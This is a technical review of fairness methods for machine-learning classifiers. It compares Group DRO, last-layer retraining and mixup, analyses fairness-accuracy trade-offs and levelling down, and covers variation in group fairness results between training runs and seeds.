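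They then tested whether balance was the explanation. They varied the size of the small subgroups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, separately for the original training data and the retraining data, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. To make the comparison fair, they also gave ordinary training the cases set aside for retraining. Retraining clearly helped only when its data were more balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. A retrained model did about as well as one trained on equally balanced data from the start, and the correlation between their results was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

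On each of the four datasets, retraining with the usual proportions and no rebalancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to hidden rebalancing and weak baselines. The earlier study used upsampling for its ordinary networks on CelebA and CivilComments, where upsampling does badly, so there was a lot of room for improvement. On Waterbirds, it retrained on validation images, which are more balanced than the training images.

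A related method, automatic feature reweighting, appears to need no group labels because it gives more weight to retraining examples that the original network predicted poorly. Within a class, each example's weight is proportional to $e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$, where $\hat p_i$ is the probability the network gave to the correct label and $\gamma$ is a hyperparameter. With $\gamma=4$, an example with a probability of 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with 0.9. Small subgroups contain many of the poorly predicted examples, so this weighting indirectly balances the subgroups.

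Retraining can still repair a network that a poor choice of rebalancing has damaged, because fitting a single layer is much more stable than training a whole network. It also requires balanced data only for the retraining set. However, Hill and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who already has a well-balanced training set would gain little from retraining. Exact balance is not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the subgroups approached equal size.

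### Group DRO and last-layer retraining with very little data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026) compared the two methods under much harsher conditions. Its eight artificially skewed datasets had 800 training images each, with only eight in each minority subgroup and two more for validation. A ninth dataset, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions and had at least 93 training images per subgroup. The researchers trained one ordinary network per dataset and then tried to correct it with each method. The worst-group accuracies, with true subgroup labels, were:

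| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority subgroups | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Squares, one minority subgroup | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Smiling faces, two | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiling faces, one | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| Blond hair, two | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Blond hair, one | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| Cancer tissue, two | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
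| Cancer tissue, one | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Group DRO was more dependable across datasets than last-layer retraining. Its worst-group accuracy was higher on seven of the nine datasets and averaged 48%, compared with 36% for last-layer retraining and 22% for the uncorrected networks. Its lead in average accuracy across the four subgroups was smaller, at 71.3% to 68.8%. The study used only one starting network per dataset, so its results cannot establish which method varies less from run to run.

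The design put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, the researchers retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, usually only 32. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On the follicle images, the network started with only 81.6% accuracy on a retraining set of 372 images, and last-layer retraining achieved the highest worst-group accuracy of any method in the study. Wang and colleagues' experiment with ProME had the same weakness because they also refitted the last layer on training images.

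Group DRO started from the finished ordinary network and trained it further, often for several hundred more passes through the data, with strong weight decay. The researchers kept the version with the best average subgroup accuracy in validation, but they had chosen the ordinary network by overall accuracy. They did not give ordinary training the same extra passes, weight decay and selection rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the way Group DRO weights subgroups.

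With two validation images per minority subgroup, choosing the final model depended partly on luck. When the researchers repeated the experiment with automatically generated subgroup labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the smiling-face data rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, even though most of the labels in one minority subgroup were wrong. Worse labels are unlikely to have caused this 36-point improvement.

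The most successful method in the study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which edits training images until the network's prediction changes, then adds the edited images whose true class has not changed to the training set. It had the highest average subgroup accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But it relied on a second classifier, trained on balanced data, to label the true class of each edited image. This classifier stood in for a human expert and gave the method information that the others did not have.

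### Where the studies disagree

Group DRO's results vary widely across these studies. It beat ordinary training on Waterbirds by 17 to 28 points in the recent papers on new methods and by an average of 26 points in the reproducibility study. In NH-Fair, it slightly lowered the worse-off group's score on average.

On Waterbirds, much of the conflict arises because NH-Fair scores the two backgrounds instead of the four combinations of bird and background. Tan and colleagues' figures for equalised odds make it possible to connect the two measures. For each species, they take the difference in accuracy between the backgrounds, then average over the two species. If the average is 33 points, at least one species must have a difference of 33 points or more, so its accuracy on the harder background can be at most 67%. This gives an upper limit on the worst of the four combinations:

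| Training | Accuracy, worse of two backgrounds | Average difference between backgrounds | Highest possible accuracy, worst of four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 33.5 points | 66.5% |
| Group DRO | 84.5% | 32.7 points | 67.3% |
| Mixup across groups | 86.0% | 18.6 points | 81.4% |
| Resampling | 84.9% | 9.1 points | 90.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.1% | 2.2 points | 97.8% |

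NH-Fair's carefully tuned baseline is no better than the baselines in other papers when measured by the four combinations. Resampling sharply reduced the classifier's dependence on the background but raised the two-background score by less than a point, so most of its benefit does not show in that score.

Group DRO's limit of 67.3% still conflicts with the 87% to 91% in other papers, probably because NH-Fair used the two backgrounds as subgroups. Grouping by the shortcut attribute alone also failed in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, because it leaves the shortcut intact. NH-Fair's results may therefore be weak evidence of how Group DRO performs with subgroups that also depend on the label.

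Results for mixup also conflict. Yao and colleagues found that plain mixup lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but in NH-Fair, mixup nearly halved the difference between backgrounds. Tan and colleagues blended images from different groups instead of random pairs, which is closer to LISA, Yao and colleagues' own method.

The remaining differences depend partly on the datasets. The reproducibility study used extremely strong shortcuts, with 98% of the images in at least one class following the pattern, and tested on data with many exceptions. NH-Fair's face and skin datasets have no planted shortcuts, and their test data resemble the training data, so a method that breaks shortcuts has much less to correct.

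The two studies also differed in tuning. The reproducibility study trained its networks from random weights and selected them by overall accuracy on validation data that contained the same shortcut. Tan and colleagues started from pretrained weights, which generally raised overall accuracy without harming the worse-off group, and selected ordinarily trained models by their scores in both groups. Part of Group DRO's gain in the reproducibility study may therefore be achievable with pretraining and better model selection, although neither study separates their effects.

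## The cost in accuracy and who bears it

Studies of fairness methods usually report how much average accuracy falls compared with ordinary training. Accuracy may fall because the fairness criterion rules out the most accurate classifier, because limited data make the fairer target harder to estimate, or because the training algorithm stops short of the best model that meets the criterion. More data can reduce the estimation loss and a better algorithm can reduce the optimisation loss, but neither can remove a loss that the criterion itself requires.

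### One model for two groups

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) separates the accuracy lost to the fairness criterion from the accuracy lost to limited data. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on each group's error and on the gap between the groups' errors, and strictly better on at least one of these. The main results are for linear regression with squared error, and an appendix extends the analysis to logistic regression, a common classifier.

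A case with one feature shows both costs. The feature $x$ is always −1 or +1, and the outcome is a slope times $x$ plus random noise with a variance of 1. The slope is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. If a single model with slope $\beta$ has to serve everyone, its expected squared errors are

$$E_A=1+(\beta-1)^2,\qquad E_B=1+(\beta-2)^2$$

If A makes up 80% of the population, the choices include:

| Slope of the shared model | A's error | B's error | Average |
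|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (best for A) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 1.2 (ordinary training) | 1.04 | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 (equal errors) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2.0 (best for B) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

Every slope from 1 to 2 is on the frontier, because any change that lowers one group's error raises the other's. A slope of 0.8 is off the frontier because it gives A the same error as ordinary training, 1.04, but gives B a higher error, 2.44. The developer could therefore lower B's error without raising A's.

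Requiring equal errors raises the average error from 1.16 to 1.25, however much data the developer has. Group A's error rises by 0.21 and group B's falls by 0.39. Demographic parity can also raise error, since Zhao and Gordon's bound sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates.

The loss of accuracy in this example arises only because one model has to serve both groups. With a separate slope for each group, both errors would be 1.00 and there would be no trade-off. But Fallah and colleagues point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act is commonly read as forbidding lenders to use different models for different groups.

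### What limited data adds

Now suppose that the developer has to estimate the slopes from 80 people in A and 20 in B. A natural estimate of the best shared slope is a weighted average of the two groups' estimated slopes. The weight $\lambda$ on A is 0.8 for ordinary training and 0.5 for equal errors. Fallah and colleagues prove that no other estimator has a lower worst-case expected loss if the developer already knows the distribution of the features. On average, estimation raises each group's error in this example by

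$$\frac{\lambda^2}{n_A}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_B}$$

The variance of the estimate is 0.010 for ordinary training and 0.016 for equal errors. It is about 56% higher for the fairer target because half of that target depends on only 20 people. With 50 people from each group, it would fall to 0.010.

In any single training set, the estimate will miss its target in one direction or the other. If $\beta$ is the target and $\hat\beta$ the estimate, the error of a group with true slope $\beta_g$ changes by

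$$(\hat\beta-\beta)^2+2(\hat\beta-\beta)(\beta-\beta_g)$$

With the target at 1.5, a typical estimate might be 1.625. A's error then rises by 0.14, to 1.39, while B's falls by 0.11, to 1.14. The mean of the two errors rises by only 0.016, because the last term has opposite signs in the two groups and cancels. A small total loss can therefore come with a much larger shift of error from one group to the other, and here a model meant to equalise errors has a gap of 0.25. Four times as much data would cut the total loss to a quarter but only halve the gap.

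Even with equal sample sizes, estimation can increase error more for one group than for the other. In a simulation by Fallah and colleagues with 30 people per group, the group with more widely spread features had the larger average increase in error. When the spread was equal but the samples were 50 and 30, the increases were about the same. If the developer also has to estimate the distribution of the features, error rises further, by an amount that grows with the difference between the groups' best models. The best sampling plan then moves towards equal numbers from each group, even if the developer gives one group more weight.

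The optimisation loss is zero in the one-feature case because the error has a single minimum that is easy to find. Neural network training is not guaranteed to find the lowest error, so its optimisation loss may be above zero. In Kliachkin and colleagues' Virginia experiment, a well-chosen penalty almost met the same limits as constrained training at a lower loss, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of the increase in loss from constrained training was avoidable.

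### Why average accuracy is the wrong ledger

Even if a developer knew the cause of a fall in average accuracy, the average would not show who bore it. Suppose that group A makes up 80% of the population and has an error rate of 10%, while group B has an error rate of 20%. Changing the training could have any of these results:

| Result | A's error | B's error | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
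| Before the change | 10% | 20% | 12.0% | 10 points |
| Both gain | 9% | 16% | 10.4% | 7 points |
| B gains at A's expense | 14% | 18% | 14.8% | 4 points |
| Both lose | 13% | 22% | 14.8% | 9 points |
| A gains at B's expense | 8% | 22% | 10.8% | 14 points |

Two of the changes raise average error by the same 2.8 points and narrow the gap, but one helps the worse-off group and the other harms everyone. The last change lowers average error while making the worse-off group's results worse. (The gap always widens in that case, but it can also widen when both groups gain, if the better-off group gains more.)

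RandAugment helped both groups on every dataset in NH-Fair, whereas adversarial debiasing raised error rates for both men and women in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on the Adult dataset.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) observed in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that most papers proposing a fairness method report overall accuracy and a gap between groups, often the difference in true positive rates. These figures do not show whether the disadvantaged group is better off. They recommend judging a classifier by the error of its worst-performing group.

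### Levelling down

Levelling down makes groups more equal by worsening results for the better-off without helping the worst-off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace it to two common practices used together. Developers use fairness criteria that require a rate to be equal across groups without specifying what that rate should be, then choose the most accurate model that meets those criteria.

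Their main example is a system that predicts future lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A developer could catch more cancers among Black patients by changing uncertain "low risk" predictions for them to "high risk", though this would also cause more false alarms. At some point, further changes would reduce accuracy too much. The developer could still narrow the gap by changing uncertain "high risk" predictions for white patients to "low risk", but more white patients would then have undiagnosed cancer and no Black patient would benefit.

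Equalising two groups' rates with the least loss of accuracy worsens results for one group while improving them for the other. If the predicted risks are correct, moving a Black patient with a 49% risk into the "high risk" class adds only 0.02 expected errors, but moving one with a 30% risk adds 0.4. Moving a white patient with a 51% risk into the "low risk" class adds 0.02 and also narrows the gap. Raising only the lower rate reduces average accuracy more, so a developer who compares methods by average accuracy will tend to reject it.

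Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the results they show, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. They acknowledge that such results do not show whether the losses were necessary. They propose requiring minimum rates instead of equal ones, such as a minimum share of cancers the system must find in every group.

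In older experiments, Zietlow and colleagues trained classifiers on 13 CelebA labels, with men and women as the groups, and tested existing methods including oversampling, adversarial debiasing, fairness penalties and Fair Mixup. All of these methods lowered accuracy for both groups compared with their ordinary baselines. All but one also lowered the true positive rate, which several of them were meant to equalise.

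Their explanation is that a large network reaches near-zero training error, which leaves a fairness constraint with nothing to correct. The accuracy gap between groups on new images then depends on how well the network generalises to each group. A method can still narrow that gap by making the network worse overall, for example by adding noise to its updates, as long as the better-off group loses more accuracy.

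If poor generalisation is the problem, more varied training images should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated new faces by blending the internal codes that an image generator assigns to similar photographs with the same label. With 10,000 training images, this raised accuracy for the worse-off sex from 85.7% to 85.9% and overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected this very small improvement in accuracy.

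A trade-off reappeared when they split each sex by true label and generated images for whichever of the four subgroups was doing worst. With 160,000 training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. The finding that every group loses accuracy therefore applies to particular methods and to groups defined by sex alone, and does not contradict Group DRO's gains on CelebA, where the subgroups also depend on the label.

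### Gains and losses on tabular data

More recent evidence from tabular data points the other way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on 32 tasks, which combined four kinds of model with eight pairings of dataset and sensitive attribute. The data came from Adult, COMPAS and records of credit, bank marketing and healthcare needs. They ran each method 20 times per task, with a new random split of the data each time, and tested whether each group's rates had changed significantly. The table covers all 256 combinations of method and task. A positive prediction is always the favourable one, such as good credit.

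| Rate | Advantaged group, fell | Advantaged group, rose | Disadvantaged group, rose | Disadvantaged group, fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share of positive predictions) | 52.0% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 3.1% |
| True positive rate | 50.8% | 7.4% | 55.5% | 4.3% |
| False positive rate | 45.7% | 6.6% | 60.9% | 2.7% |

The methods usually helped disadvantaged groups and hurt advantaged ones, which Chen and colleagues call a zero-sum trade-off. Adversarial debiasing fit this pattern but was less reliable than most of the other methods. On average it raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate from 60.5% to 64.9% and lowered the advantaged group's from 70.4% to 65.4%. The disadvantaged group's rate rose significantly in 16 of the 32 tasks and fell in 4.

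The pattern also held in 12 more tasks with four groups defined by two attributes. Across seven methods, the selection rate of the least favoured group rose in 68% of cases and fell in 5%. The most favoured group's rate fell in 49% and rose in 18%. Results for the second most favoured group were evenly mixed.

Chen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those for images because models trained on tabular data do not fit that data perfectly. The average training error was 9%, so the methods had errors to redistribute, and the changes they made on the training data carried over to the test data.

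These results do not show that worst-subgroup error fell, because the study measures selection and true and false positive rates for each group, not error. A group's error rate depends on how many of its members have positive labels. If that share is $\pi$, the error rate changes by

$$-\pi\,\Delta\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\Delta\text{FPR}$$

Reweighting, one of the eight methods, raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by 5.5 points on average and its false positive rate by 3.8. Changes of that size lower the group's error rate only if more than about 41% of its members have positive labels. In Adult, 11% of women do, so their error rate would rise by about 2.8 points. The corresponding changes for the advantaged group would lower men's error rate by about 1.2 points. These figures are estimates rather than results for Adult, because the averages cover many datasets, but they show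 that decisions about a group can become more favourable and less accurate at the same time.

### Treating only the disadvantaged group

A developer who wants to give a disadvantaged group more favourable decisions might try changing only that group's decisions. Chen and colleagues tested this with MirrorFair, the strongest of their eight methods, which combines predictions from models trained on the real data and on a counterfactual version of it. They used MirrorFair's predictions for the disadvantaged group and the original model's predictions for everyone else.

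Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, the advantaged group's selection rate was higher in 19 of the 32 tasks and lower in one. The disadvantaged group's results were statistically the same in 31 tasks. Accuracy was about the same, rising in two tasks and falling in two. The difference in selection rates between the groups was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one, because the advantaged group's rate had not been lowered.

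Leaving the advantaged group's decisions alone benefits that group almost by definition. The more informative finding is that it did not lower accuracy. A harsher alternative, which set the disadvantaged group's threshold to equalize selection rates between the groups, was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks.

This approach requires more favourable decisions overall, raising the selection rate by 3.3 points instead of 2.3. A lender with a fixed budget could approve the extra loans only by refusing other applicants. It also requires each person's group as an input when making a decision and applies different rules to different groups, which may be illegal in lending or hiring.

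### When accuracy and fairness improve together

A developer can avoid a trade-off if the current model is off the frontier, or if better information moves the frontier. Biased labels can also make a trade-off appear where none exists. Suppose that 40 of 100 women are qualified for a job but past recruiters recorded only 30 of them as qualified. Measured against those records, a classifier that judged all 100 women correctly would have an error rate of 10%, while one that copied the recruiters' mistakes would seem perfect. Switching from the second classifier to the first would therefore appear to reduce accuracy while actually increasing it.

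*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of missing information on US property taxes, using data on 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 across 95% of US counties. Local assessors estimate each home's value, and the owner's tax is proportional to the estimate. When assessors have little information, their estimates tend towards the average. If they value a \$100,000 home and a \$500,000 home at \$300,000 each, the owner of the cheaper home pays tax on three times its value and the owner of the more expensive one on 60%. Better information would make the estimates more accurate and the tax fairer.

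The researchers measured accuracy by the average percentage error and fairness by how evenly the estimates tracked sale prices across cheap and expensive homes. They ran two experiments:

| Information added | Counties tested | Significant changes in both measures | Both improved | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features of the home, to a simple model | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood, to existing assessments | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

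The census experiment is the more demanding test because it started from the assessments that counties actually use. It produced significant changes in only 15% of counties, but nearly all of those were improvements on both measures. The census data did not include race, yet estimates tended to fall in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

Property tax appeals can make assessments more accurate on average but the tax less fair, because owners of expensive homes appeal more often and successful appeals correct overestimates mainly for them. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by sale price appealed at four times the rate of those in the bottom fifth.

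The study tests new information rather than fairness constraints, and it measures fairness across homes of different values rather than across groups of people. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use good data and models. The results therefore show that many counties have room to improve, but not that they would face no trade-off after improving.

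### When equality can justify a loss

Some philosophers hold that equality is good in itself, and that levelling down is therefore an improvement in at least one respect. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that anyone who does needs some indirect benefit to justify levelling down.

Such a benefit is most plausible when people compete for something scarce. If a college has always spent far more on men's sports than on women's and cannot afford to raise women's funding to the same level, fairness may require cutting the men's. The same can apply to a classifier that ranks applicants for a fixed number of jobs, because an unjustified advantage for one group disadvantages another. Levelling down can also serve as a temporary protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether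 same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support for their cause.

Diagnosis is different because finding a white patient's cancer does not use up a diagnosis that a Black patient could have had. Deliberately missing that cancer therefore only adds harm. A loss of accuracy for one group is easier to defend if another group cannot gain without it, as when one slope has to serve both A and B. The developer then has to decide how much harm to one group is acceptable for a given benefit to the other.

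That decision should also depend on the kind of error. In cancer screening, a missed case usually does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. A developer might reasonably accept many more false alarms in the worse-served group to find a few more cancers there, even though that group's measured accuracy would fall.

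## Variation between training runs

Many of the differences between methods are only a few percentage points, which chance can produce. Sampling noise arises because a test set contains a limited number of cases from each subgroup, so a measured error rate differs from the true one. Training noise arises because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so repeating it with another seed gives a different classifier. A larger test set reduces only sampling noise, and more training runs reduce only training noise.

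### Small test subgroups

An accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ cases has a standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy on 100 cases, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many cases.

Picking out the worst subgroup adds a bias. Suppose that a classifier is right for exactly 70% of every subgroup in the population, and that the test set has 100 cases from each. By chance, some subgroups will score above 70% and others below, and worst-group accuracy is by definition the lowest score. On average, it comes out at roughly:

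| Number of subgroups | Average measured worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 16 | 62% |
| 100 | 58% |

In every row, the classifier is equally accurate for all subgroups. Worst-group accuracies from datasets with different numbers of subgroups are therefore not directly comparable. A developer who divides the data into more subgroups will measure a lower worst-group accuracy, even if the classifier's true accuracy is the same for all of them.

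Measured accuracy gaps between groups tend to overstate the true gaps. If two groups of 100 both have a true accuracy of 70%, the measured gap between them averages about 5 points, because a gap counts as positive whichever group is ahead. A reported gap of 5 points between groups of this size is therefore weak evidence of any inequality.

Comparing two classifiers on the same cases is less noisy, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their accuracies. The standard error of that difference is about 2.8 percentage points if the classifiers disagree on 8 of the 100 cases, and about 6.3 if they disagree on 40.

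When a developer averages the accuracy of $k$ training runs on the same $n$ test cases, the variance of the result is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation between runs. If that is 2 points, five runs on 100 cases give a standard error of 4.7 points, hardly better than the 5.0 from a single run. With 1,000 test cases, five runs give 1.7 points and one run gives 2.5. Repeated runs therefore add little until the test subgroup is reasonably large.

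### The order of the training examples

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of training noise. They trained a small neural network on the ACSIncome data for 300 epochs (passes through the data), with sex as the sensitive attribute. They measured unfairness as the average of the differences between men and women in true positive rate and in false positive rate. In each run, they recorded this measure after every epoch from the 100th on.

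They then separated the effects of data order and starting weights by doing 50 runs with each one held fixed. When the runs had the same data order but different starting weights, their curves were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they had the same starting weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The pattern was the same for an employment task and for detecting smiles in CelebA. It weakened slightly with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

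The gap also changed a lot from one epoch to the next, long after overall accuracy had settled. Most of the instability came from the smallest subgroup, high-earning women. The share of them whose predicted class changed at least once was almost twice that of any other subgroup. Predictions are less certain for cases with few training examples, so a small update can move their scores across the decision threshold. The same number of changed predictions also alters the rate of a small subgroup more than that of a large one.

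The gap depends most on the examples a model has seen most recently. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. Within about an epoch, their gaps had converged, whatever their earlier history. This suggests that choosing the final batches is a quick way to change the gap. When those batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women, one extra epoch narrowed the gap about as much as standard fairness methods did, with little effect on overall performance. The gap widened when the batches contained three low-earning women for every high-earning one, so somebody could make a classifier less fair just by reordering its training data.

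Measuring variation between epochs instead of between runs may also save computation. The gaps from 200 separate runs had nearly the same distribution as the gaps from 200 epochs of one run, and a statistical test found no significant difference. A developer who cannot do 50 runs could look at the last 50 epochs of one run instead. This probably fails if training ends with very small steps, as it often does, because the late epochs would then all give nearly the same model. It also leaves out variation from how the data are split, which the study held fixed.

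Language models showed the same instability. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 models to detect toxic text, using several seeds for each. They compared posts that mention religion with posts that do not, and measured the equalised odds gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. On the HateXplain dataset, DeBERTa-large's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while its gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. In the main comparison of the 14 models on that dataset, the best and worst gaps were only about 0.15 apart, so changing one model's seed could affect the gap more than choosing a different model. On a much larger dataset of online comments, the gap varied by at most about 0.05 between seeds.

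### Six seeds of a speech recogniser

Most studies of bias in speech recognition train one system per configuration and report an interval that reflects only sampling noise. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured the variation between training runs, which such an interval omits. They fine-tuned a speech model with 2 billion parameters on 460 hours of recordings six times, from the same starting weights but with a different seed each time. Because the task was transcription, not classification, they measured error by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words spoken.

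Black speakers had the highest error rate of the ethnic groups. Their rate spanned 4.68 points over the six seeds, 2.7 times the width of the 95% interval from a single run (1.76 points). This ratio probably understates the variation between seeds relative to sampling error. Six draws from a normal distribution typically span about 2.5 standard deviations, while a 95% interval spans about 3.9, so the standard deviation between seeds was around four times the standard error from the test sample.

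Enlarging a test set can make the estimate from a single run more precise without much reducing the variation between seeds. In a test of speakers with different accents, one group had only 51 recordings. Ginjala and colleagues expanded the test set from 2,333 recordings to a balanced set of 8,998, which made the single-run interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates nine times narrower. The standard deviation of that ratio between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

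Validation on held-out recordings of the kind used for training would not have revealed the problem, because the six models' word error rates differed by only 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice. Differences in overall accuracy on unfamiliar speech explain part of the variation in group gaps between seeds. They explain almost all of the variation in the accent ratio, but 81% of the variance in the gap between ethnic groups remained after adjusting for overall accuracy.

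One experiment compared the effect of the seed with that of audio compression, using nine runs that combined three seeds with three compression levels. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8%, but for gender and age, compression accounted for about 90%. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the relative importance of the seed on most measures, but training for three epochs instead of one did not reduce the variation. All of these estimates are based on only a few runs of one family of models.

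### Why adversarial training is less stable

Adversarial debiasing has an extra source of instability, because the classifier's target moves. A toy version leaves out the income task and follows two numbers. Let $c$ be the difference between men's and women's average scores, and $a$ the weight that the adversary gives to the score when it guesses that someone is a man. The adversary gains $a\times c$ from the score. At each step, it adds half of $c$ to $a$ to increase its gain, and the classifier then subtracts half of the new $a$ from $c$ to reduce it. The last column shows a direct penalty of $c^2/2$ with the same step size:

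| Step | Adversary's weight $a$ | Gap $c$ with the adversary | Gap $c$ with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.11 | −1.02 | 0.02 |
| 9 | −1.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

By step 3, the gap has passed through zero, but the adversary's weight is still large, so the classifier overshoots and starts to favour women. The adversary then needs several steps to reverse its guess, and the cycle continues, so the final gap depends on when training stops. The penalty, by contrast, depends only on the current gap, so it weakens as the gap closes. In real training, the task loss and the random batches alter this path and can dampen the swings or push the classifier into a different solution. The multipliers in constrained training can cause similar swings, and the results of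 constrained optimisers also differed noticeably between runs on census data.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, report that Zhang and colleagues' method can make a classifier jump between local minima instead of settling in one, and sometimes collapse into giving everyone the same prediction. On the Adult dataset, the method's best accuracy was 84.3% when the equalised odds gap was limited to 0.02. With a limit of 0.01, it was 75.4%, about the same as a constant prediction.

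To remedy this, they froze an ordinarily trained classifier and trained only a correction to its scores against the adversary, which keeps the result close to a model that already works. With the limit at 0.01, the corrected model reached 83.5%. Across many settings, with five runs of each, the corrected models generally had higher average accuracy and less spread than the usual adversarial ones at similar levels of fairness, though the best results were about equal. The plotted spread combines differences between settings with differences between seeds, so it doesn't measure training noise alone. The similar best results suggest that adversarial training can match a steadier method if a developer has the time and data to search for a good run.

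The December 2025 results in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* come closer to a direct comparison of stability. They give the demographic parity gap between men and women on Adult, in percentage points, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Training | Parity gap | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Direct penalty on the parity gap | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 0.4 |
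| The paper's own penalty | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Adversary | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 1.3 |

The average gap was the same with the adversary as with ordinary training, but the adversary's results varied about eight times as much. Some of its runs must have been much fairer than ordinary training and others much less fair. Each of the ten runs in the main experiments used a different split of the data, so the variation probably reflects the split as well as the seed. The split cannot explain why results varied so much more with the adversary than with the penalties, but poor tuning might.

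A method's results can vary little between training runs and still be poor. The direct penalty on the parity gap consistently widened the gap in true positive rates, from 8.4 ± 3.2 points to 20.2 ± 1.1.

### Thin evidence on mixup and Group DRO

Much less is known about how mixup and Group DRO vary with the seed. Tan and colleagues report that in NH-Fair, the standard deviation of overall accuracy on CelebA over five runs was 0.17 points for Group DRO, 0.18 for ordinary training, 0.19 for the adversarial method LAFTR, 0.27 for mixup across groups and 0.59 for the GapReg penalty. Low variation in overall accuracy is weak evidence that results for the worst-off group are stable. LAFTR's overall accuracy varied about as much as ordinary training's on CelebA, but its results for the worse-off group on Facet varied widely.

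Worst-group accuracy on the standard image datasets usually varies little between training runs. Recent papers report spreads of 0.2 to 1.3 points for Group DRO, 0.6 to 2.3 for the mixup method LISA, and 0.3 to 4.7 for ordinary training. The reproducibility study also found Group DRO fairly dependable across datasets, but it used only one starting network per dataset.

A standard deviation from so few runs is very uncertain. If five runs give a value of 1 point, the true value could plausibly be between 0.6 and 2.9 points. Papers also tune their methods differently, which affects the spread. The figures are therefore compatible with Group DRO varying less between runs than ordinary training, but they are not enough to rank Group DRO, mixup and the penalties.

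### Choosing a model by a noisy score

As NH-Fair's validation results suggested, the best of many candidates often owes part of its score to chance. When developers choose by worst-group accuracy, how much of the winner's lead is real depends on how much the candidates truly differ. If their true worst-group accuracies have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the validation score has a standard error of $\sigma$, the real share of any lead over the average candidate is about

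$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\tau=2$ points and 100 validation cases in the worst subgroup ($\sigma=4.6$ points), 16% of a candidate's measured lead over the average is real. A candidate that scores 10 points above the average is then only about 1.6 points better. With 400 validation cases in the subgroup, the share would rise to 43%.

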